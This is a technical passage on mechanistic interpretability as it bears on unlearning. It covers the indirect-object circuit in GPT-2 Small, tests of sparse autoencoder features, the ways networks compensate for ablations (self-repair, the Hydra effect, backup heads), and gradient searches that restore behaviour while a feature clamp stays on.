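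Completeness is the criterion that bears on removal. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer, and either one is enough for a logit difference of 3.5. The first route alone scores 3.5, so it is perfectly faithful, and it is minimal if removing any one of its parts makes it fail. Yet deleting the whole route from the model leaves the score at 3.5, because the second route is still there. The completeness test detects this when $K$ is the whole first route. Removing $K$ leaves the circuit with no heads and a score of about zero, while the model still scores 3.5.

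The real circuit was faithful, with a gap of 0.46, or 13% of the model's score. It also passed minimality, although some heads contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference. Completeness was harder to establish because there are too many subsets to try. The gap was small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst subset one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score, so the 26 heads evidently do not account for everything the model can use.

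Measuring faithfulness alone would not have revealed this problem. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, but random subsets were enough to show that it was incomplete. Neither circuit includes the MLPs, which stayed in place throughout. The model could not do the task after Wang and colleagues ablated every MLP beyond the first layer.

A search can also return one of several circuits that work equally well. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search on a simple copying task in five Pythia models. The 75 circuits they found differed in structure depending on how common the input words were, but showed no reliable sign of computing anything different. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Cutting a connection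 found in only one circuit would therefore probably leave the copying intact.

### A yardstick made from labels

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used the IOI circuit to test SAE features. Their SAEs worked on the activity of individual attention heads, not on the residual stream. For comparison, they built a dictionary by hand, using what the circuit had shown to matter. It describes each prompt $p$ by three attributes: the indirect object's name (IO), the subject's name (S) and which of the two comes first (Pos). An activation is then approximately

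$$a(p) \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average over all prompts. The vector for an attribute value is the average activation on prompts with that value, minus the overall average:

$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{IO}=\text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

Suppose that a head's average output is (2, 1) overall, (5, 1) when the indirect object is Mary and (1, 3) when it is Paul. Subtracting the overall average from each name's average gives a vector for that name, (3, 0) for Mary and (−1, 2) for Paul. To change Mary to Paul in an activation of (5.2, 0.9), an experimenter subtracts the Mary vector and adds the Paul vector, which gives (1.2, 2.9). The edit preserves the activation's small deviation from the name's average, (0.2, −0.1), which may carry other information.

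Makelov and colleagues swapped names rather than erasing them, because a swap has a known right answer. Subtracting each prompt's own name vector without adding another would erase the name in the way that the labelled form of LEACE does. For comparison, they ran the model on the same prompt with Paul in place of Mary and copied the resulting activations into the original run. An edit succeeds if it leads to the same next token as copying those activations. They edited all the heads with the same role together to get a clear effect.

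In the first version of their paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) report that edits using hand-made vectors matched the real swap more than 80% of the time wherever the test was informative. The test was often uninformative for the subject's name, because changing John to another subject usually leaves "Mary" as the answer, so making no edit also matches the real swap.

The choice of attributes mattered. Describing each prompt by its first, second and third names approximated the model's behaviour poorly, though it sounds just as natural. Makelov and colleagues could choose good attributes because others had already worked out the circuit, but nobody has a comparable list of attributes for knowledge of virology.

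### Changing a few SAE features

An SAE has no feature labelled "the indirect object is Mary", and it may spread that information over several features. The control test therefore allows any small set. Let $a_s$ be the original activation and $a_t$ the one from the prompt with the changed name. The test looks for a set $R$ of features to remove and a set $A$ to add, with at most $k$ features in total, that minimise

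$$\Big\lVert a_s - \sum_{i \in R} \alpha_i u_i + \sum_{i \in A} \beta_i u_i - a_t \Big\rVert$$

where $u_i$ is a feature's direction, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are its activations on the original and changed prompts. An exact search would take too long, so Makelov and colleagues picked features one at a time.

An edit that changes few features can still be imprecise. A dictionary could have a separate feature for every combination of the two names and their order. Swapping one such feature for another would give the right answer but overwrite everything the activation represents. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the SAE's reconstruction each edit removed.

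They trained some SAEs only on IOI prompts and others on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. In the first version of the paper, they tested only the older SAE design, with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, and concluded that SAEs trained on either dataset fell short of the hand-made vectors. For the final version, they also trained two newer designs, TopK and gated SAEs, on IOI prompts. Gated SAEs compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly.

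| Dictionary | Features changed | Result of the control test |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made from labels | 2 | Above 80% agreement with the real swap |
| SAE trained on IOI prompts, older design | 2 to 6 | Markedly worse; it could change the order of the names, but the indirect object only slightly |
| SAE trained on IOI prompts, gated or TopK | 2 | Competitive with the hand-made dictionary, especially TopK |
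| SAE trained on web text, older design | Often 32 or more | Weak; some edits nearly replaced the whole reconstruction |

The newer designs show that an SAE can isolate these attributes without labels, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The SAEs were trained only on IOI prompts, and the TopK version allowed exactly three active features, the same number as the attributes. The search also used the target activation and could pick different features for every prompt, whereas an unlearning edit must normally use features fixed in advance. Failure under these conditions is therefore stronger evidence against a dictionary than success is in its favour.

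The web-text result is more relevant to unlearning, since researchers usually edit with SAEs trained on general text. In the first version of the paper, these SAEs did no better than SAEs trained on IOI prompts with their feature directions fixed at random. It is unclear how much of this was due to the older SAE design. In a separate experiment on a four-layer model trained on children's stories, Makelov and colleagues used TopK SAEs, a newer design, trained on the same text as the model. Changing as many as eight features still did not match the effect of hand-made vectors, so a newer design alone may not be enough.

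Another of their tests comes closer to removal. It deletes the SAE's whole reconstruction and leaves only the average activation plus the reconstruction error. If $L$ is the logit difference, the score is

$$1 - \frac{|L_{\text{error kept}} - L_{\text{average only}}|}{|L_{\text{unedited}} - L_{\text{average only}}|}$$

Suppose that $L$ is 3.3 before the edit, 0.3 with only the average, and 1.3 with the error added back. The score is then about 0.67, and the error alone accounts for a third of the original effect. SAEs of an older design scored well on this test when trained on IOI prompts, but not when trained on web text. The error of the web-text SAEs therefore probably carried part of what the model needed for the task, and that part would have remained even with every feature in the dictionary switched off.

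Labels helped in larger models too. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, ran similar swaps on school science questions in Gemma-2-2B. Averaged over layers, directions trained with labels changed the answer as intended 88% of the time, compared with 82% for selected coordinates of the ordinary activation vector and 70% for selected SAE features. They did not test SAEs on IOI, so this result supports the general pattern but does not confirm the IOI findings. Simple vectors made from labels can also be improved on. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a follow-up competition on the same benchmark, reports substantial improvements from nonlinear methods.

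### Occlusion and over-splitting

One name mover head showed two ways an SAE can miss information that a model uses. At the final word, this head's query (the vector that determines where it attends) represents both names and their order. Both names matter about equally, since ablating either one changes the logit difference by about 0.5.

The SAEs nevertheless learned features mostly for names as indirect objects, and few for names as subjects. At the best sparsity setting, 81% to 85% of names had a recognisable feature for their role as indirect object, but only 5% to 10% had one for their role as subject. The gap remained when Makelov and colleagues tried dictionaries of up to 8,192 features and more training prompts than there were possible combinations of the attributes. They call this feature occlusion.

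The likely cause is that the vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer than those for subjects. When Makelov and colleagues artificially shortened them, the SAEs learned more features for subjects. Zehavi and colleagues' analysis of the reconstruction loss also supports this explanation, since larger concepts contribute more to the loss. Unlike absorption, occlusion does not require one concept to imply the other. An experimenter who searched this dictionary for features representing subject names would find few and might wrongly conclude that the head ignores the subject.

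The order of the names had the opposite problem. It has only two possible values, so two features should be enough, but the SAEs often used ten or more. Each feature had no clear meaning and was active on a small group of prompts, with little overlap between groups. This over-splitting is harder to deal with than the split San Francisco feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, because these features have no labels to find them by.

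More data would probably not fix this fragmentation. SAEs trained from different random starting points or on different data learned similar pieces more often than chance would predict. Makelov and colleagues also built artificial data with two overlapping clusters. A dictionary with 1,000 partly random features achieved a lower training loss than the best dictionary with one feature per cluster, and they estimate that this would hold even with unlimited data. The training objective can therefore favour the fragmented solution. They add that fragmentation need not be an error, since the order of the names may not be part of the sparsest description of the model's activity.

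### What the task can and cannot show

Knowing the mechanism lets researchers predict failures and test those predictions. The circuit depends on one name being repeated, so Wang and colleagues added a sentence that also repeated the other name, such as "Mary had a good day." The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of John, the name already repeated, had no such effect.

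*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that the isolated circuit does better than the full model on the same sentences, because it lacks the connections that carry information from the repeated "Mary". The full model uses all the same components, with ten additional connections. An edit designed around the circuit found on the original template might miss those connections.

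A small change in wording can make a model fail at this task. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, found that GPT-2 Small failed on 93.3% of prompts in which John gave away "the keys", compared with 7.5% for seven other objects. The SAE feature most strongly associated with failure had a label about cryptographic keys. Zeroing it lowered accuracy on the "keys" prompts from 6.7% to 4.4%, so the feature was responding to the word "keys" rather than causing the failures.

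Their scoring differs from the logit difference, which may explain part of this result. They counted any first word other than the right name as a failure, so a continuation such as "the" would fail even if the model still preferred Mary to John. The logit difference compares only the two names. It can detect the effect of a single head, but it can't show whether the model would have named anyone.

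GPT-2 Small is also a poor guide to how an edit affects other abilities, because it has so few. Mueller and colleagues found that it answered 92% of IOI prompts correctly but no more than 10% of the questions in any of their arithmetic and multiple-choice tests. Llama-3.1 8B is far larger but scored 71% on IOI, so size alone doesn't determine performance on the task. Larger models may well solve it differently.

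The choice between two names is the most serious limitation for questions about removal. Cui and colleagues counted a clamp on SAE features as successful when it turned a positive logit difference negative, and they could restore the right answer in all 37 such cases with the clamp still on. The reversal itself should already have cast doubt on removal, because a model that confidently answers "John" must still be tracking the names in the sentence. Invented logits make the difference clear. "Paul" stands for any name that does not appear in the sentence:

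| State of the model | Mary | John | Paul | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 12 | 8.5 | 4 | +3.5 |
| The edit reverses the choice | 8.5 | 12 | 4 | −3.5 |
| The edit hides which name is repeated | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| The model no longer tracks names | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The most negative score comes from a model whose ability to track names is intact. A score of zero could mean that the model has lost track of the names or only that it can't choose between them. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by checking whether the model still favors the two names over names that aren't in the sentence. To support a claim about name tracking in general, the experimenter would also need prompts that require it but don't repeat a name, such as a sentence that introduces one person and later calls for that person's name.

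## How later parts of the network compensate for an ablation

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads in GPT-2 Small, the logit difference between the two candidate names fell by only 5%, because backup heads copied the right name instead. They identified the backups as the eight heads that afterward had the largest direct effect on the logit difference. Before the ablation, four of these heads behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two mainly copied the subject's name.

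Someone who measured only the 5% drop might have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered. An attempt to remove the skill by cutting the name movers, its main components, would have left it almost intact.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A component's direct effect on an answer is what its own output adds to that answer's logit, with every other component held at its original value. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when the component is ablated and the later parts of the network are free to respond. For a single head, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the gap between the two:

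$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Self-repair is $\Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$, where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Ablating the head removes that 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network has made up 60% of the loss.

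Positive self-repair doesn't always mean that the capability has survived. For example, imagine two networks, each with a main component that adds 5 to the right answer's score. In the first, a later component always cancels 40% of what the main component adds. In the second, a backup adds 2, but only when the main component fails.

| Later component | Score before ablation | Score after ablation | Change | Self-repair |
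|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels 40% of the signal | 5 − 2 = 3 | 0 | −3 | 2 |
| Adds 2 if the main component fails | 5 | 2 | −3 | 2 |

Self-repair is the same in both networks, but only the network with a backup still favours the right answer. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) describe similar toy models in *The Hydra Effect*. They call the cancelling pattern "erasure" and found both patterns in a real language model.

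### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played professionally. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the last token with its output on a different prompt, and compared the layer's direct and total effects.

McGrath et al. (2023) expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, since the ablation might also break later layers that depend on it. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other later attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones. Late MLP layers,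 which normally lower the logit of the model's preferred token, also lowered it less after the ablation.

In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention did more of the compensating after ablations in earlier layers, but by layer 23 of 32 nearly all of it came from MLPs erasing less. The MLP response is weaker evidence that the model can get the fact from somewhere else.

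Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 Small developed backup components because of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training updates occasionally break components, which would favour networks with backups, but they did not test this.

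### Single heads on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow test, so Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text (a million tokens for Pythia-1B). They measured each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, across several model families and sizes.

The repair was usually incomplete and very noisy. When a single head was ablated, the rest of the network might compensate for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear mechanism, but they identified two contributors.

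One is the normalisation step just before the logits, which divides the final residual-stream vector by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that the other components wrote counts for slightly more. If nothing else responds, the change in the right token's logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

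Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in length offsets more than half of the loss from ablating the head. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair.

Zero ablation can exaggerate this effect. In one head of Pythia-160M, replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text gave $S/S'$ above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens, while setting the output to zero did so on all of them. Zeroing a head that had been helping the right answer sometimes raised that answer's logit.

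The compensation also comes from a small number of MLP neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less of it after the ablation. Different prompts involve different neurons, which may explain some of the noise. Both mechanisms increase the effect of the information that remains after the ablation, without giving the model new information about the answer.

### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

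Most methods for finding a circuit rank components by how much they matter in the intact model, so they can easily miss a backup. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant component on every such measure. Their method, CoAx, ablates each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of main heads. A head's score is the growth in its effect:

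$$\text{comp}_u(\mathcal{P}) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_{\mathcal{P}} - z_{\mathcal{P} \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_{\varnothing} - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of main heads, $u$ is the candidate, and $z_A$ is the vector of logits after ablating the heads in $A$. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits, giving more weight to tokens with higher probability under the intact model. A head whose effect rises from 0.1 in the intact model to 0.8 after the removal scores 0.7. An important head still scores zero if its effect is 2 in both cases.

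Gong and colleagues tested CoAx on the name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 Small. On their prompts, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. CoAx distinguished these eight from the other 133 candidate heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best measure taken in the intact model. The result was specific to the name movers, since the AUROC averaged only 0.40 when they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage.

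To test whether the backup heads were maintaining the score, the researchers removed the name movers and froze the backups at their original outputs so that they could not respond to the removal. The score fell by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads that CoAx ranked highest instead lowered the score by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. The score still favored the correct name by about 1.7 with the known backups frozen and by about 1.4 with the CoAx heads frozen, so neither set fully explains how the model kept the capability.

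The method also makes the circuit a better description of the model. Let $r(X)$ be the drop in the logit difference when a network $X$ loses the name movers. The incompleteness of a circuit $C$, compared with the full model $M$, is

$$D(C) = |r(M) - r(C)|$$

If the full model loses 0.3 and a circuit without backups loses 0.8, the circuit's incompleteness is 0.5. Gong and colleagues measured these values:

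| Heads in the circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Main circuit without backups | 0.47 |
| Main circuit plus random heads | 0.50 |
| Circuit as Wang and colleagues documented it | 0.30 |
| Main circuit plus eight heads from CoAx | 0.24 |
| Main circuit plus heads with the largest effect after the removal | 0.18 |

CoAx halved the incompleteness, but choosing the heads with the largest effect after the removal reduced it further. Gong and colleagues point out that ablating those heads changed the model's output quite differently from ablating the known backups. These heads may therefore match the size of the model's response without producing it.

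The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. CoAx scores correlated positively with measured repair in eleven of twelve test cases, which covered four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only about 0.12. Adding the heads CoAx selected to circuits for repeated text worked better than adding random heads in all eight other models tested, but it worked better than adding the model's next-strongest heads of the same type in only five.

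The method suggests that someone trying to remove a skill could work in rounds, ablating the main heads, looking for heads that have become important, ablating those too, and repeating. Each round may also further damage other abilities.

### Do backups switch on, or were they active all along?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of what looks like repair is already present in the intact model. In their account, some later components constantly oppose a main component's signal. Ablating the main component ends this opposition, so an experimenter who sees the model only before and after the ablation may think that something has switched on.

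#### Varying the signal gradually

To test this, they took pairs of prompts with opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false version of it, and recorded the main component's activation on both. They then set the activation to various points on the line through the two values, some between them and some beyond. A dose $\lambda$ of +1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation from the other prompt, and 0 is the midpoint, which doesn't favour either answer.

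If a later component switches on only when the signal is lost, its contribution $E$ to the right answer should stay flat at first and then rise. Between −1 and +1, Ahmad and colleagues instead found something close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The constant "own" is what the component contributes when the signal is neutral. The slope $\gamma$ is negative for components that they call counterweights, which contribute more as the signal weakens. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted slope was −0.73 and the constant averaged −0.22 over true and false statements, which gives these contributions:

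| Dose | State of the main signal | Neuron's contribution to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Intact | −0.94 |
| 0 | Neutral | −0.22 |
| −1 | Reversed | +0.51 |

Neutralising the signal raises the neuron's contribution by 0.73, which would count as compensation in an ablation study. But the neuron still works slightly against the right answer, though less than before.

Ahmad and colleagues ran the true-or-false test on four models with seven to nine billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Of the 81 later neurons and other directions that these neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 strengthened the signal. These proportions may not hold for components in general, because they come from directions selected for their link to words for truth or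 falsehood. The researchers also varied the signal in two of GPT-2 Small's name movers. Seven of the ten heads in later layers followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

#### Where an ordinary ablation lands

Any fixed replacement value $v$ corresponds to some dose. If $a$ is the component's normal activation, $a'$ its activation on the paired prompt and $m$ the midpoint between them, the dose is

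$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}$$

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 4 on the false version, with a neutral value of 5. If dose is measured so that the neutral value is 0, the true value is 1 and the false value is −1, setting the neuron to zero on the true statement gives a dose of 2 × 5 / (−2) = −5. This pushes the signal well past its value for the false statement instead of removing it. Beyond −1, the later components' responses level off and no longer change linearly with the dose, so we learn little from the result about how the network normally behaves.

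Mean ablation is close to neutral on average but not on every prompt. The average value fell outside the normal range on 40% of prompt pairs for one of the two name movers and on 8% for the other.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a similar problem with setting activations to zero. Zeroing twelve neurons in a small Qwen model cut its preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons' activations were nearly the same on every question, so zeroing them removed a constant the model relied on, and probably not knowledge of any particular capital.

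Ahmad and colleagues did not test SAE features, but the formula can be used to calculate a comparable dose for a feature clamp. If a biology feature activates at 10 on biology text and 0 elsewhere, clamping it to zero gives a dose of −1, the value for ordinary text without biology. Clamping it to −20, about the strength Farrell and colleagues needed for their question about bats, gives a dose of −5, far outside the normal range.

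#### What would settle the disagreement

Both studies found that compensation is gradual. Gong and colleagues saw the backups' response grow as they removed more of the name movers. The backups already contributed 0.57 before any ablation, so as a group they were not dormant. These results support the dose account for this circuit. CoAx remains just as useful, because a head whose effect grows from small to large is hard to spot in the intact model whether or not it was completely inactive.

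The studies differ more on which heads matter. Ahmad and colleagues found that one of the two negative name movers had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, while the slopes of the five backup heads that followed the law add up to only −0.31. If adding the slopes is a fair guide, most of the compensation came from a negative name mover suppressing the right name less, and a smaller part from backup heads copying it. Gong and colleagues found that the backups' direct contribution rose by 1.11. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Gong and colleagues removed three name movers, while Ahmad and colleagues altered the signal in two and left the third free to respond. The difference between weaker suppression and copying matters for removal because only copying supplies the name by another route.

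A straight line predicted intermediate doses fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance in the four larger models, but a curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the error. This is good evidence that the response is smooth, but not that it is exactly proportional to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues say their account would be refuted in any setting where a component with almost no coupling to the signal in the intact model became active under ablation.

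Two of the known backup heads might be switches, since their slopes were too small to distinguish from zero. They would be switches if they copy the name once all three name movers are removed but don't respond when the signal weakens slightly. Running both methods on the same heads and prompts, with small steps near the intact state, could settle the question for this circuit.

Experiments on Pythia-410M suggest that both kinds of response can occur together. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten retrieval heads, one at a time. As the removals continued, backup heads contributed more, and the heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped suppressing it. The researchers then left the retrieval heads in place and cut only their direct input to selected later heads. The backups barely responded, so they were evidently not reacting just to the missing direct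 input.

That result counts against the simplest version of the dose account, in which every compensating head reads the lost signal directly. But the signal could also reach a head through other components, as Ahmad and colleagues found with one negative name mover. Its response was curved until they controlled the other negative name mover together with the main heads, and then it became a straight line.

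How the compensation arises affects how to plan an edit. If it comes from components that were already opposing the ablated ones, researchers may be able to predict which components will respond. In the four larger models, the alignment between components' weights predicted the strength of their coupling moderately to strongly, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. If some backups switch on only after an ablation, researchers would have to ablate the main components to find them.

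### Several circuits for one task

A skill can also survive an ablation without any compensation, because the model may already have had a second route. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, one task can have several circuits that each reproduce the same behaviour but share few connections. The score for an answer is roughly a sum of contributions from many connections, and different parts of that sum can each be enough to produce the answer. Suppose ten connections contribute 1 point each and the answer needs 4. Connections 1 to 4 are then a sufficient circuit, and so are connections 5 to 8. Cutting the first four leaves 6 points, so the model still gives the same answer.

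Having several circuits for a capability doesn't always make it harder to remove. The copying circuits that Makou and colleagues found mostly shared a core, so an edit to that core might disable all of them at once. Their smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task, such as choosing a name in sentences with three people. Each circuit worked on the other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. An edit designed around one variant could therefore miss the mechanism behind another.

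The effect of an ablation also depends on the size of the components removed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that ablating one task's circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks harmed an unrelated task about as much as the intended one. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, but few of their neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next. Ablating large components therefore risks broad side effects, while the model may still perform the task on other examples if only small components are ablated.

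Finding several ways to disrupt an answer does not show that a model has several ways to produce it. Yavuz tested two-step questions, such as one that goes from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Replacing the activations of twelve neurons with their values from the first step alone made the model prefer the intermediate answer, here "France", in 28 of 32 cases across three small models. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of twelve. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer, but this does not show that the model could still produce the original answer if one of those subsets were removed.

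### A circuit with no strong backup

Some ablations leave little for the rest of the network to restore. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models distinguish sentences that should continue with a person from those that should continue with a thing. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a word such as "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" with one such as "storm". They scored each model by the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average logit of several hundred nouns for things.

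The researchers searched for circuits in GPT-2 Small and in three models with three to four billion parameters. A circuit that restored at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence needed 1.7% of the connections in Qwen 3 and 7% to 13% in the others. Replacing the signals on the 20 most important connections with those from the opposite sentence left less than 10% of the difference in every model, while at least 58% remained for every other group of 20 that they tried. The rest of the network could respond in these tests, but it did not make up the loss.

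Punzo and colleagues then deleted the whole circuit and searched the remaining connections for a backup. The best backup they found restored less than 0.05% of the difference. When they deleted only the top 20 connections, the best backup restored between 1.6% and 5.6%, depending on the model.

GPT-2 Small has backups for choosing names, so the model alone doesn't explain why the animacy circuits lack a strong one. The position of the ablation may explain the difference. Name movers are close to the output, and removing them leaves the names available for other heads to copy. In the animacy circuits, one of the most important connections runs from the input to the first MLP block. Blocking the verb's information there may keep it from nearly everything downstream, including any backup. But an edit so close to the input would probably affect many other abilities.

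Punzo and colleagues note that a backup could still exist if it is spread over very many connections or if only a different search would find it. The circuits also depended on the kind of sentence used to find them. When both the sentences and the expected answers changed, the original circuits' accuracy fell to between 5% and 52%, while the full models still scored 84% to 94%. The models must therefore use connections outside these circuits to handle animacy in other settings.

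### What is known about SAE features

Nearly all of this evidence comes from ablating layers, heads, neurons or the connections between components. McGrath and colleagues left open whether features show a Hydra effect. Features could well behave differently, because clamping one in the residual stream overrides everything earlier components have written along its direction at that position. Two earlier heads that write the same information there therefore cannot compensate for each other. Later heads can still restore it, for example by copying it from a token position the clamp did not affect.

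*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports an experiment that ablated features at layer 9 of GPT-2 on sentences where the model has to choose a name. Ablating a feature for one name lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average when that name was the right answer, and had almost no effect otherwise. Ablating fifteen such features together still left the model correct on 98% of prompts. The paper attributes this to redundant pathways, but there are simpler explanations. A drop of 0.67 is too small to reverse a typical logit difference in this task, and the fifteen features might do little for names they don't represent. The experiment did not measure whether later layers changed their behaviour.

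In other experiments, any compensation by later layers was too weak to preserve performance on the tested inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes tasks that a model has to work out from examples in the prompt. On one task, ablating nine features at the last token reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Marks and colleagues likewise eliminated subject–verb agreement by ablating a few features.

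The freezing test that Gong and colleagues used for heads could show whether self-repair follows a feature clamp. Suppose a clamp lowers a score from 3.5 to 2.5. If the score falls to 1.5 when the experimenter keeps the clamp on and freezes a later head at its original output, that head had been restoring 1 point, and the edit would need to include it. If freezing later heads and MLPs makes no difference, the remaining score probably comes from information that the clamp never changed, such as other features or the reconstruction error.

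## Searching for another route while the edit stays on

Freezing later heads shows whether a network repairs a feature edit by itself, but not whether the information left by a clamp is enough to restore the behaviour with a little outside help. In June 2026, Cui and colleagues introduced a test for this, called post-intervention recovery. They leave the clamp on and search for a small vector that, when added to the edited activation, restores the suppressed behaviour without moving the clamped features. If such a vector exists, the features causally affect the behaviour, but clamping them doesn't block every route to it.

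### How the search works

The test uses only valid flips, which are inputs where the model normally shows the behaviour but stops under the clamp. Other inputs leave nothing to recover, because the model either got them wrong before the edit or still gets them right under the clamp. The recovery rate therefore describes only the cases in which the edit worked. If a clamp changed 10 answers out of 1,000 and the search restored 9 of them, the rate would be 90%.

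Let $h'$ be the edited activation, $\delta$ the added vector, and $A$ a matrix whose columns are the encoder directions of the clamped features. For each valid flip, the search tries to solve

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}(h' + \delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad A^{\mathsf T}\delta = 0, \quad \lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the behaviour has returned, which for a multiple-choice question means that the model gives the correct letter a high probability. The encoder computes each feature from the activation's component along that feature's encoder direction, so a $\delta$ perpendicular to the clamped features' encoder directions cannot change the values the SAE computes for them. The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the search from overwriting the activation.

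The search starts from $\delta = 0$ and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the loss, which shows how each small change to $\delta$ would affect the behaviour.
2. Remove the part of the gradient that lies along the forbidden directions: $g \leftarrow g - A(A^{\mathsf T}A)^{+}A^{\mathsf T}g$.
3. Move $\delta$ a little way against what remains of the gradient, and shorten $\delta$ if it has become longer than $\varepsilon$.

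The model's weights never change, and the clamp stays on throughout. Afterwards, Cui and colleagues measure how far the clamped features moved.

### The three-number example, continued

In the earlier example, clamping feature 1 to −3 gave the vector (−3, 2, 0.5), whose third coordinate is the reconstruction error. A later component with weights (1, 0, 4) then scored −1. The behaviour needs a score above 1, so it stopped. The table shows what several added vectors would do, assuming that feature 1's encoder direction is also (1, 0, 0).

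| Added vector | New activation | Clamped feature | Score | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−3, 2, 0.5) | −3 | −1 | Stays off |
| (4, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 0.5) | 1 | 3 | Returns, but the test forbids this |
| (0, 4, 0) | (−3, 6, 0.5) | −3 | −1 | Stays off |
| (0, 0, 0.4) | (−3, 2, 0.9) | −3 | 0.6 | Stays off |
| (0, 0, 1) | (−3, 2, 1.5) | −3 | 3 | Returns |

Adding (0, 0, 1) leaves the clamped feature at −3 but raises the score from −1 to 3. A gradient search would find this vector quickly. The score rises fastest along (1, 0, 4), and removing the first coordinate, which the search may not change, leaves (0, 0, 4), the direction of the reconstruction error.

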